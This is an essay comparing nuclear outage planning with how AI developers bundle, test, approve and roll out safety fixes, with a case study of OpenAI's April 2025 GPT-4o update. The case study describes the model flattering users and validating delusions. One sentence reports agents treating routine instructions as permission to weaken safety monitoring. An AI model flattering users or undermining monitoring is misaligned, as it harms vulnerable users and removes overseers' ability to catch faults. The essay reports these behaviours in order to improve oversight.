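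Other work on patching also finds that the best schedule depends heavily on the threat. *Multi-Layer Cyber-Physical Security and Resilience for Smart Grid* (2018) cites a model of industrial control systems in which the best patching intervals become much shorter once the risk of attack is included. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, compute separate best frequencies for regular and irregular patching, so their model allows both a schedule and exceptions to it. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares patching at fixed times with patching once the combined severity of the waiting patches reaches a set level. Either can be the better choice, depending on the costs of set-up and disruption. A developer could combine them by keeping a regular release date but releasing early whenever the harm accumulated while fixes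 wait reaches K.

There is one other possible reason to wait, which is that a fix may itself be faulty. Beattie and colleagues advise system administrators to install a patch once

(chance that the patch is bad × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing it

is no greater than

chance of a break-in without the patch × cost of recovering from the break-in.

The chance of a break-in rises in the weeks after a patch comes out, while the chance that the patch will turn out to be bad falls as other people try it. "Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime" examined 136 known flaws from 1999 to 2001. Of the 112 with a patch, vendors later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Half of the problems came to light within 17.5 days. Based on when the problems appeared, the paper suggests patching after either 10 or 30 days, although 20 bad patches is a small sample and today's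 attackers move much faster.

This reason to wait mostly doesn't apply to an AI developer. An administrator who delays a patch can learn from the experience of those who install it first. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that delaying would work much less well if everyone did it. A developer is the first to run its own fix, so it has no one else's experience to learn from. Waiting three weeks to release a finished fix makes it no safer unless someone is testing it during that time.

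### How changes interact

The interval formula also assumes that fixes don't affect one another. Maintenance researchers do study dependence between machine parts. *Branching out* (2026) separates economic dependence, where doing jobs together saves money, from structural dependence, where repairing one part means working on another, and stochastic dependence, where failures tend to come together. Its replacement policies cover only economic dependence. Dekker and colleagues explain that most models include just one of these types because combining them makes the mathematics too hard. AI developers also have to worry that two fixes may each work properly alone but do harm together.

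The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of changes, since n changes make n(n−1)/2 pairs. The six fixes in the AI example make 15 pairs, and the plant's 69 changes make 2,346. If one pair in a thousand clashed, the AI developer would see a clash in about one release in 67, while the plant would average about 2.3 clashes per shutdown. These figures count only pairs, so they are too low if larger groups of changes also clash.

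Releasing n changes one at a time still produces n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each new change can interact with every earlier one, but it makes the cause of a fault easier to find. If ten changes go out together and something breaks, the cause could be any one of the ten or any of 45 pairs. If they go out one at a time and the fault appears only after the tenth, the likely cause is that change, alone or in combination with one of the other nine. Engineers then have 10 possibilities to check instead of 55, and can undo one change while keeping the rest.

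This advantage depends on noticing the fault before the next release. At 100 changes a year, one goes out every three or four days. Anthropic took over a week to find the bug that kept deleting Claude Code's reasoning, and at that rate two more changes would have gone out in the meantime. A developer that releases changes faster than it can detect faults is in effect bundling them without first testing them together.

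The cause of a problem is even harder to trace when a release includes retraining. Engineers can remove lines from a system prompt one at a time until the problem disappears, as Anthropic did. But training adjusts the same weights in response to every change, so no single change can be taken out of the finished model. Engineers have to train another version without the suspected change and test it.

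Changes can also cause trouble together simply because their effects add up. Suppose a developer scores a model's tendency to flatter people, with 10 as the highest acceptable score. The current model scores 6, and each of three planned changes adds 2. Each change passes when tested alone, with a score of 8, but together they bring the model to 12. The developer would catch the problem by measuring flattery in the combined version. OpenAI had no such measurement when it combined several changes to GPT-4o in April 2025.

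### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness by the following spring. For each update, staff tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

One stage of this training was reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and pleasing to users. Giving more weight to one signal reduces the influence of the others on the model's behaviour.

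The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic (too ready to flatter users and agree with them). The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and in some cases the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

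The combined model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written specification for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers had to choose between the good test results and a few people's impressions, and they decided to release the update.

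The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored use of the new version over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the new version had a problem. Besides flattering people, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that one user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered with praise. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

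Late Sunday night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before every launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. The company was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It also said it would announce all updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance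 because it expected users to notice little difference.

It is hard to tell how much of this the company carried out. In July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged outside verification. In this case, the informal checks that OpenAI's staff called "vibe checks" gave a better warning than the numbers did. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, nevertheless took OpenAI's reliance on them as evidence that the whole industry relies on informal judgments.

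OpenAI's account only partly supports blaming the problem on bundling the changes. It says that the changes "may have played a part" and reports no retraining with one of them left out. A system message may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with one that had unintended effects. OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but did not run a test that would have caught the problem. That test would have been just as necessary if the changes had been released one by one.

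Releasing the changes separately might still have helped. If the model had become noticeably worse after the new feedback signal went out, engineers would have known which change to investigate and could have kept the other improvements. But three small increases in flattery might also have been harder for users to notice than one large one, and the model could have ended up in the same state without the outcry that made OpenAI withdraw it. A developer that releases changes one at a time therefore needs to compare each new version with an older, fixed version as well as with the one it replaces.

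### Small releases and full evaluations

Software engineers generally prefer small, frequent releases. The best-known research comes from DORA, a Google programme that surveys people who build and run software. Its latest report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative data. It found that AI makes strong organisations stronger and the problems of struggling ones worse. According to cusy's *DORA Report 2025*, the DORA report recommends seven practices to organisations adopting AI, including working in small batches, which means breaking changes into units that developers can test quickly.

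TechTarget reports that DORA also found a modest improvement in software delivery speed among teams using AI. Faster delivery could reduce reliability, so DORA measures stability as well, partly through the rework rate, which counts unplanned releases. RedMonk explains that these are usually more common than failures, so they reveal instability that a count of failed releases would miss.

This is reasonable evidence that small batches suit ordinary software, but weaker evidence for releasing AI safety changes one at a time. It comes from a survey, and teams that work in small batches probably also have better automated tests and more disciplined habits. The measures depend on someone noticing a fault, so the GPT-4o update would have looked like a successful release by DORA's standards until Sunday.

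Small releases have another advantage, and the case for it doesn't rely on surveys. If one fix in a bundle fails its tests, the others may have to wait while engineers remove it and test again. At the roughly 18% failure rate that Beattie and colleagues found for patches, a bundle of six would have a 69% chance of including at least one bad fix. Their patches are more than twenty years old, and not every bad fix would fail a test before release. But even if only 2% of fixes were bad, about one in nine bundles of six would contain at least one, as would three in four bundles of 69.

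The argument for bundling depends on the price of a full safety evaluation. In the AI example, releasing all 100 fixes singly would cost $20 million a year in testing. Releasing them in bundles every 23 days would cost $6.3 million, counting both $3.2 million in testing and the harm done by waiting. A developer that released fixes singly on the same $3.2 million testing budget would have about $32,000 for each, less than a sixth of the price of a full evaluation. Each fix would go out sooner but after a much weaker check, and the developer would be most likely to drop slow, expensive tests such as red teaming.

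Bundling stops being worthwhile once testing is cheap enough. Holding one finished fix until the next is ready saves K and costs h/r, the harm done during the average gap between fixes. In the example, that harm is $1 million divided by 100, or $10,000. If a check costs less than this, the developer should release each fix as soon as it passes. Automated tests for ordinary software may cost only a few dollars, so the same comparison supports engineers' preference for small batches.

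The parts of an AI service don't all need the same release interval, because some take much more effort to test than others. In what Dekker and colleagues call indirect grouping, a plant sets a short basic interval and maintains each component at a whole multiple of it, so the jobs still coincide regularly. They report that this mostly works better than dividing the components into fixed groups. Every two weeks, an AI developer might release the prompt and filter changes that need the broad set of tests, and with every sixth release it might include a retrained model. The retrained model would then go through its full evaluation with the prompt and filters it will run with.

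## Agreement among engineering, safety, operations and users

The teams responsible for a retrained model, its prompts and its filters have to agree on what goes into a release before the developer can test the parts together. Nuclear operators have an established way of reaching such agreement, which is to settle in advance who proposes the work, who checks it, when the list of work closes and whom they have to tell outside the plant.

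### How a nuclear plant agrees on an outage

Under the IAEA's 2006 guidance, the joint project team for an outage reports to a decision-making unit headed by the plant manager. The team has a coordinator for each major function or piece of equipment under maintenance. Each coordinator links the team to the operations department, which runs the reactor, and the maintenance department, which repairs it. Contractors can take on whole tasks, but the operator stays responsible for safety.

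The IAEA advises freezing the scope of work three months before the outage, or ten months for major modifications, and keeping added work below about 5%. Planners need that time to order parts, write instructions and plan how to isolate each system. If a modification changes how the plant runs, operators may also need simulator training. The IAEA advises checking late additions in particular, because they can affect the systems that keep the reactor safe as well as delay the restart.

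Newer guidance is looser about additions. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Outage Optimization Strategy* (2016) allows about 5–10% added work and recommends having a procedure for adding it. The agency's *Good Practices in the Maintenance of Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (June 2025) puts the freeze on the work list typically nine months before the outage, and sometimes twelve. It advises staff to walk through the plant as close to the outage as possible to check their planning assumptions still hold. A plant that closes its list earlier will probably discover more work afterwards, so the looser limit and the earlier freeze may be related. All these figures are advice from experienced staff and don't show that one freeze date works better than another.

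An AI developer has no reason to copy these periods, because its freeze only has to leave time for testing and review, while a plant's has to leave time for making parts and training crews. If testing and review take eight days, the list should close eight days before the release. Scaling the three months to the 23-day interval in the earlier AI example would give three to six days, because three months is between an eighth and a quarter of a reactor's cycle of 12 to 24 months.

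The 5% limit doesn't transfer well either. Three late additions to a shutdown with 69 changes are about 4% of the total, but one late addition to an AI release with six changes is 17%, and it can invalidate the tests of all the others. The 2016 advice to review a revised outage schedule as rigorously as the original is more useful. Following it, a developer that accepts a late change should test the whole configuration again.

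The IAEA also describes how one nuclear operator sorts tasks into three classes when it agrees on the work with its regulator. An AI developer could sort its changes similarly.

| Class of task | At the nuclear plant | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | The plant cannot restart without it, because of its licence or for technical reasons | Blocking a known way to get help with a weapon |
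| Desirable | The regulator supervises the work, and the operator can postpone it after demonstrating that this is safe | Making a model less inclined to flatter, if its current level is tolerable for another month |
| No safety relevance | The operator decides alone | Changing the colours of the app |

According to the IAEA, agreeing on the work with the regulator before the freeze makes the outage safer. The agency lists last-minute requirements from regulators among the causes of overruns. Judgement matters most when an operator wants to postpone something, as at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor that kept running past a proposed inspection date while acid corroded its lid.

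Classing tasks as mandatory works because a plant stays shut and earns nothing until they are finished. An AI developer that hasn't finished its mandatory tasks keeps running the old version, with the hazard still in it. Refusing to approve the new version therefore puts little pressure on the developer to finish the fix, and may prolong the harm. An equally strong rule would set a date for removing the risky feature from the old version if the fix isn't ready by then.

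Plants also need an independent safety review of the planning, the preparation and the outage itself. Under the 2006 guidance, safety experts who did not help draw up the programme conduct the review and report to the outage manager and the plant's management. Under the 2016 guidance, the reviewers report directly to the plant's management, which is better because the outage manager is also responsible for finishing on time.

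How much the reviewers have to correct depends partly on who wrote the schedule. At some plants, maintenance and engineering staff write it and operations staff check it against the limits for safe operation. At others, operations staff draft a schedule within those limits, and maintenance and engineering staff check that it meets their needs. The IAEA reported in 2006 that safety reviews normally lead to fewer corrections when operations staff write the draft. This makes sense because a stopped reactor always needs some of its pumps and power supplies, and operations staff know which ones they can spare. They can fit the repairs into a safe sequence from the start, which is easier than arranging the sequence around the repairs and then making it safe.

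The IAEA gave no figures for this comparison, and a count of corrections is an imperfect measure because maintenance staff checking an operations draft may be less likely to notice a safety problem. The 2016 guidance on safety reviews doesn't repeat the comparison, but it recommends that outage planners and operations staff draw up daily charts of which safety systems must be running and fit the rest of the schedule around them. The recommended approach still starts from the needs of the running plant, though the only evidence for it is experience.

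### Who can approve or block a change to an AI model

AI developers' published safety frameworks name the people who decide on major releases. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee made the final decision, which the board could reverse. In 2025, Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

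Those frameworks were mainly about severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's covered changes to an existing model if they greatly increased its abilities or made the earlier assessment out of date, which would exclude most edits to a system prompt. Many of the changes in this comparison therefore fall outside the best-documented approval process. For example, the managers who overruled OpenAI's testers in April 2025 were dealing with flattery, which the framework did not treat as a severe risk. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe a model at launch, so they are little help in finding out who approved a later revision.

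*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes one clear owner for the process of restricting or withdrawing a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Each company would write a plan listing who is on the response team, who can make which decisions, and who takes over if the top managers are unavailable. The paper suggests basing this work in a security operations centre, a team that typically works round the clock to protect an organisation's systems. It doesn't recommend how a company should divide the authority to decide.

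Having one person decide suits an emergency, when there is no time for a committee. For planned changes, nuclear plants combine a joint team with one manager who makes the final decision. An AI developer could do the same, provided that the manager has to see any objection from the safety staff and answer it in writing.

O'Brien and colleagues also describe industries where many people can stop the work. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it, and Amazon's customer service staff can withdraw a product that buyers report as defective. Either the company or an independent safety board can pause a vaccine trial after a participant falls ill. Restarting the trial takes longer because the board has to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then review.

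Suppose four departments review each change, and each department spots 40% of the bad changes and wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones. If any department can block a release, and they make their mistakes independently, they stop 87% of the bad changes (1 − 0.6⁴) and about 19% of the good ones (1 − 0.95⁴). If a release is blocked only when all four object, they stop less than 3% of the bad changes. Real departments share information and assumptions, so even with a veto each they would stop less than 87% of the bad changes. But a wrongly blocked change usually delays a developer by only a few weeks, so a mistaken veto does less harm than it would at a plant waiting to restart.

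The person who holds a veto must also dare to use it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They found that people often knew about the hazards beforehand but their organisations didn't act on them. They recommend senior jobs dedicated to safety and a culture that rewards "curmudgeons", people who are relentlessly critical. They also warn that organisations can go through the motions of managing risk without reducing it, as a department would if it approved every release.

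### Who does the job of operations

An AI developer has many engineers and usually a safety team. It is less clear who does the job of a plant's operations department, which watches the running system day and night, knows its safe limits and stops it if necessary.

Site reliability engineers, who keep the servers running, already watch the service constantly. But they mostly measure speed and errors, so a model that promptly agrees with a user's delusion looks healthy to them. Product managers follow what users like, and the small group of users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it. Trust and safety teams, who deal with misuse and harmful content, are the closest match, but they may not know which part of the configuration changed that morning.

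The security operations centre that O'Brien and colleagues propose would cover more of the job. Its staff would analyse records of how people use the model, gather intelligence about attackers, respond to incidents, and work with the model's developers to decide what should trigger an alarm. But such a centre is designed mainly to catch attackers, so its staff would also have to sample ordinary conversations to notice a model becoming sycophantic.

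*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) better describes what the team needs to know. It summarises studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that rarely have serious accidents. These organisations always keep a small group who understand the current situation in depth and constantly check whether the system's behaviour comes from its known inputs or something else. Anyone in the organisation can raise an alarm and halt operations. The studies describe organisations with good records, so they can't prove that these habits prevent accidents. But the advice fits the 2025 faults in Anthropic's Claude models, where finding the cause required knowledge of both the recent infrastructure changes and the users' complaints.

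If this team worked like operations at some nuclear plants, it would write the first draft of the release schedule. In the draft, the team would set out how many changes it could watch at once, which alarms had to be working and when enough people would be on duty. The people who train and test the models would then check that the draft left them enough time. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Friday, and a team planning around its own shifts would probably have started the rollout earlier in the week.

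Dietterich goes further and suggests that AI systems should watch the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. This could work if people keep control of the monitoring, because letting an AI system stop a release is much less risky than letting it decide how closely people monitor the release. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

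### Notice, pinned versions and retired models

A plant also has to coordinate with the people who depend on its power. Before an outage, it tells the grid operator when it plans to reconnect. The IAEA's 2006 guidance suggests adding a margin to the best estimate of that date, perhaps 10% of the outage's length. The guidance also notes that competitive electricity markets often reward a plant more for being predictable than for finishing as fast as possible.

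Businesses that build products on an AI model need similar warning. They can usually request the model by an alias, which points to the version the developer currently recommends, or by a pinned identifier, which points to one fixed version. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026), a guide for website operators, covers both options at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A customer that pins a version can test the next one before switching, instead of discovering a change when its product breaks.

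Customers who pin an old version don't get safety fixes made to the new one. The fix in the earlier example prevents $1 million of harm a year. If a fifth of that harm comes through customers who stay on the old version for six months, $100,000 of it continues during that time. That is more than the $63,000 of harm that occurs if the fix waits a full 23 days for the next release. A developer that worries about its release interval should therefore worry about pinned versions too. It may still be able to change the filters around a pinned model, but it should tell those customers if it does.

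The developer eventually withdraws the old version, as OpenAI has done in stages with GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. It then set an end date of 23 October for the oldest API version, which dates from the model's debut on 13 May 2024. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reported on 20 October that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027. It warned website owners that their plugins might be using GPT-4o mini. Notice to a plugin's maker may never reach the people who rely on the plugin.

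Many people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT did not accept its removal. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a campaign called Keep4o that was still active eight months later. In an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, users complained that the new models had become stupider and asked for the old one back. On 7 October a supporter using the name BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, without its training data or methods, which would spare OpenAI the cost of running it. But once other people have the weights, the developer can no longer impose a safety modification, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposal.

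The pattern is repeating. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported on 24 November that OpenAI had set a date for withdrawing GPT-5.6 while GPT-6.2 was already rolling out. Fans called the replacement inferior, and users described the change as painful.

These reports show that some people come to depend on a particular model's personality and lose something when it goes. They don't show how many users object, since people who are content with a new model have little reason to campaign. This loss is a good reason to give long notice and change models gradually. It is a weaker reason to let users decide on safety changes, because people can be attached to the behaviour a developer is trying to correct. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o, for example, for excessive flattery.

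Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies hardly ever delete a retired model completely. Some models keep running after they leave the app, and at least one company keeps its old models in storage. A developer could therefore extend access to an old model for a customer that can't switch in time, if the developer is willing to pay for the computing and the hazard allows it.

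Customers such as emergency services and energy companies need a fallback as well as notice. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree with these customers beforehand on what to use if a model has to be withdrawn suddenly. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and the contract should state that the developer may withdraw the model. Providing a fallback is the part of the arrangement most like a reactor shutdown, when the electricity grid has to get power from elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues add that, in some uses, limiting the role of AI in the first place may be safer than relying on a fallback.

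### Deadlines and reviewers' time

One argument for shutdown windows is that a fixed date makes people review changes properly. The IAEA's 2016 guidance partly supports this. It describes readiness reviews held, for example, 18, 12, 6 and 3 months before an outage. At each review, managers can remove work that is behind schedule, which they can identify only because the outage has a date.

But dates also put people under pressure. The 2016 guidance warns that shortening an outage can make an overrun more likely, because it leaves less time to deal with surprises. In 2006 the IAEA observed that people naturally rush to restart a plant after an unplanned stop. Kroll and colleagues list permanent rush among the conditions that lead to disasters. In one of their examples, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8, which then had a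 series of fatal accidents. Since they study disasters, their cases can't show how many rushed projects ended well.

Whether a date helps probably depends on what happens to a change that isn't ready. If the change can wait for the next window, everyone knows when to decide. If the company has promised to deliver that change by then, reviewers have a reason to overlook problems. Frequent windows reduce this pressure because missing one matters less. In the earlier example, a safety change that misses a window allows about $63,000 of harm at the AI developer. At the plant, where each waiting fix allows $0.5 million of harm a year and the next shutdown is 1.7 years away, it allows about $870,000. Delaying the launch of a major new model matters more, because a competitor may be about to release its own.

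Reviewers also need enough time before the date arrives, and AI is now writing changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

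The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. When people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. Even so, developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes or make more follow-up fixes.

That last result is encouraging, and it suggests that less human review doesn't necessarily make software worse. It is less reassuring for changes to a model's behaviour. People reverse a change only after they notice a fault, and they notice a broken button sooner than a model that has become slightly too agreeable. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the change. The company makes customer-support software, so the study can't establish how well the company's approach would work for safety changes to a model.

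A fixed date makes a shortage of reviewers harder to see, because changes may still go out on time after shorter reviews instead of piling up in a queue that anyone can count. Suppose a team has 120 hours for review in each window and needs 20 hours to review a change properly, so it can handle six changes. If AI doubles the number of changes to twelve, the team can spend ten hours on each or hold six back. Holding back six safety changes for one 23-day window would allow about $380,000 of harm in the earlier example, while another 120 hours of review at $200 an hour would cost $24,000.

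The scope freeze can protect reviewers if the developer limits the list to what reviewers can properly check. This works for a temporary rush, but if twelve changes keep arriving for each window and the team can review only six, thirty will be waiting after five windows. The developer then has to find more qualified reviewers, show that automated review is good enough for some kinds of change, or make fewer changes.

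## Making a change while the service keeps running

Plants make their largest changes while stopped, because stopping gives workers access to the equipment, lets operators remove the energy and material that could hurt the workers, and ends the public's exposure to the fault that the work is meant to fix. An AI developer that keeps its service running has to arrange each of these separately, though people tend to think of them as one thing because a shutdown provides them together.

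| What stopping provides | At a plant | In an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Inspectors enter the vessels and welders cut the pipes | Engineers work on a copy of the model, prompt or filter |
| Removal of hazardous energy or material | Crews drain, cool and isolate the equipment | Engineers keep users away from the copy and disconnect its tools |
| An end to the public's exposure | The faulty unit is no longer running | Copying doesn't provide this; the original keeps answering people |

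### The hazards of a stopped plant

A shutdown also brings dangers. Four days after a large reactor stops, its fuel still gives off around 10 megawatts of decay heat. Pumps have to carry this heat away while crews are taking pumps, generators and power lines out of service for repair.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review of Refueling Outage Risk* (2000) examined 19 refuelling outages from 1999. In 15 of the 16 outages at pressurised-water reactors, operators lowered the water in the reactor a few days after shutdown so that inspectors could get into the steam generators sooner. If cooling had failed then, the remaining water would have started to boil within 9 to 24 minutes.

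The low-water stage typically lasted about 22 hours. The analysts estimated that a plant built up about 10% of its annual at-power risk of core damage in that time, which makes each of those hours about forty times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. This estimate is rough. It uses the top of the analysts' range for the risk at low water, and the bottom would give about 2%. The plants' own estimates for a whole outage differed by a factor of more than 400, mostly because the plants used different models. The analysts therefore trusted the models to show which stages of an outage were most dangerous, but not to give the absolute risk.

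Two of the 19 outages included a loss of shutdown cooling, and in another the operators lowered the water level by mistake. The NRC didn't classify any of these events as risk-significant, partly because the plants had kept more backup equipment ready than the rules required. Operators lowered the water early to save time, but the plants that did it soonest had slightly longer outages on average, though with so few outages the difference may be due to chance.

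Stopping an AI service abruptly can do harm, even though the service has no decay heat as a reactor does. An agent halfway through moving a company's files may leave some in the old place and some in the new one. People who rely on the service also have to find a substitute, which may have weaker safeguards.

### On-line maintenance

American nuclear plants moved a lot of maintenance out of their outages in the 1990s. According to *The Effects of the On-line Maintenance Work Management Strategy* (Nielsen, 1997), few had previously worked on important safety equipment while the reactor was running. Repairs waited until the next outage, and a plant could have thousands pending. Plants changed this mainly to save money, since a day off the grid cost about $300,000 and buying replacement power could double that.

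Plants can do on-line maintenance because they typically have two or more trains, which are separate sets of safety equipment that can each do the same job. Crews can repair one train while another stands ready. The plant's licence limits how long it can run with a train out of service, and if the repair takes longer than that, the operators often have to shut the reactor down.

These limits applied to each system separately. In 1994 an NRC official warned that some plants were taking several systems out of service at once, which could leave a plant in a condition nobody had analysed. The federal maintenance rule, which took effect in 1996, said that plants should consider all the equipment out of service at the time (NRC, 1998).

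In the programme Nielsen describes, planners control these combinations with a calendar. Each system has a fixed week in a repeating 13-week cycle, and planners choose which systems share a week so that the plant always keeps enough protection. Staff agree on the jobs ten weeks ahead. Six weeks ahead, an engineer checks the plan against a mathematical model of the plant's risks, and the list of jobs closes three weeks before the work. The engineer also checks any change staff make during the week of the work.

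This calendar is very close to a set of shutdown windows for a plant that doesn't shut down. Its dates are fixed to prevent too many safeguards from being out of action together, a reason that doesn't depend on stopping the plant and also applies to AI. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests a day and has two filters that each catch 90% of them. If the filters make their mistakes independently, one harmful request a day gets past both on average, but ten get through if one filter is switched off.

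Engineers can usually load a new filter before removing the old one, but they may have to switch off one that is malfunctioning. The developer could use a calendar to stop another team from replacing the second filter, or the monitoring, in the same week. It could also set a time limit, after which it would restrict the service if the first filter still wasn't back. Unlike a plant's spare pump, which can do the whole job, a second filter trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same requests as the first.

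Outages became much shorter as on-line maintenance spread. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, puts the average American refuelling outage at 3.1 months in 1990, 2.1 in 1995 and 1.4 in 2000. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports a further fall from 46 days in 2012 to 34 in 2018. On-line maintenance was not the only cause, because plants were also planning their outages better and scheduling fewer modifications during them.

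The effect on safety is less clear. Nielsen cites a study of emergency diesel generators in which the chance of a generator failing on demand fell from 2% in the early 1980s to 1.4% around 1990, while on-line maintenance increased. But the share of time a generator was out of service rose from 0.7% to 2%. Together, the chance that a particular generator would not work when needed rose from about 2.7% to 3.4%.

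The combined figure leaves out an important benefit, which is that a generator serviced while the reactor is running is available during the outage, when the water may be minutes from boiling. The IAEA also advises that more on-line maintenance leaves more redundancy in the safety systems during outages. The operator of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania calculated that the risk from its on-line maintenance fell by more than 20% over three years.

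The number of significant safety events per plant also fell, but it had been falling since 1985, before most plants changed their maintenance. Nielsen, who worked for the industry body that issued guidance on on-line maintenance, concluded that the practice had improved safety. He acknowledged that he was assuming cause and effect, since many plants had changed their management and working culture at the same time. He also described a case in which workers went beyond the programme's guidelines and accidentally disabled safety systems. The record shows that plants can do this work safely with the reactor running, but it is weaker evidence that doing so makes them safer.

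### Moving users to a repaired copy

An AI developer works on a copy instead of relying on spare equipment, and can test that copy on real requests before anyone depends on it. *Wactorz* (2026) describes software for agents that work with physical devices. The software keeps an active version and a shadow version of each model. Both receive the same inputs, but nobody acts on the shadow version's output. This isolates the shadow version in the plant's sense, since a faulty fix can't hurt anyone. However, the test can't show how people would respond to the new version's answers, and a shadow agent can't get very far in a task if engineers have disconnected its tools.

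The next step is a staged rollout. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes first releasing each new version to 1–5% of traffic. Staff watch the error rate, customers' ratings and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person.

Suppose a developer moves 1% of traffic to the fixed version on the first day, 10% on the second, 50% on the third and all of it on the fourth. Until the fourth day, everyone who hasn't been moved is still using the flawed version.

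| Day | Share on the fixed version | Share on the flawed version | Flawed version's total so far, in full days of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 1.89 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 2.39 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 2.39 |

The flawed version handles 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 2.39 full days' worth of traffic during the rollout. It also handles all traffic during the testing and review that come first. If those take eight days, the total is 10.39 days, so shortening the tests could reduce exposure more than speeding up the rollout.

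Releasing a fix slowly exposes fewer people to any fault in it. If the developer releases the fix to everyone at once and takes a day to notice a fault, the fault affects a full day's traffic. In the staged rollout, it affects 1% of a day's traffic if staff notice it at the end of the first day, 11% at the end of the second and 61% at the end of the third.

Suppose the flaw does h of harm a day, the fix has a serious fault with probability p, and that fault would do D of harm a day if everyone had the new version. If staff would notice the fault after one day either way, the staged rollout does less harm on average when:

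0.99pD > 2.39h

In the earlier AI example, an ordinary flaw does $1 million of harm a year, or about $2,700 a day, so the staged rollout allows about $6,500 of harm. If 2% of fixes have a serious fault, the rollout is justified only if such a fault would do more than about $330,000 of harm a day, or 120 times as much as the original flaw. A serious fault in a retrained model with hundreds of millions of users could easily do that much. A fault in a small adjustment to one filter probably couldn't, so if the adjustment has passed its tests, the developer should release it faster.

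With six-hour stages, the flawed version would serve only 0.6 days' worth of traffic, but each stage has to be long enough to reveal faults in the new version. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a fault affects one in 10,000. A 1% stage lasting a day would include one faulty conversation on average, which staff would probably miss or dismiss as a fluke. There would be about ten the next day at 10% and fifty the day after at 50%, so staff might not recognise the problem until the third day.

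A developer can also choose which users move to the fixed version first. If a flaw mainly endangers children, moving their accounts on the first day would remove most of the harm while most traffic stayed on the old version. But children would then be the first exposed to any fault in the fix, so this makes sense only if the existing flaw is clearly the greater danger.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

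A staged rollout protects users only from faults in the changes that go through it. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, was gradually rolling out a security fix when a related change made outside that rollout caused an outage. The company published a detailed account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

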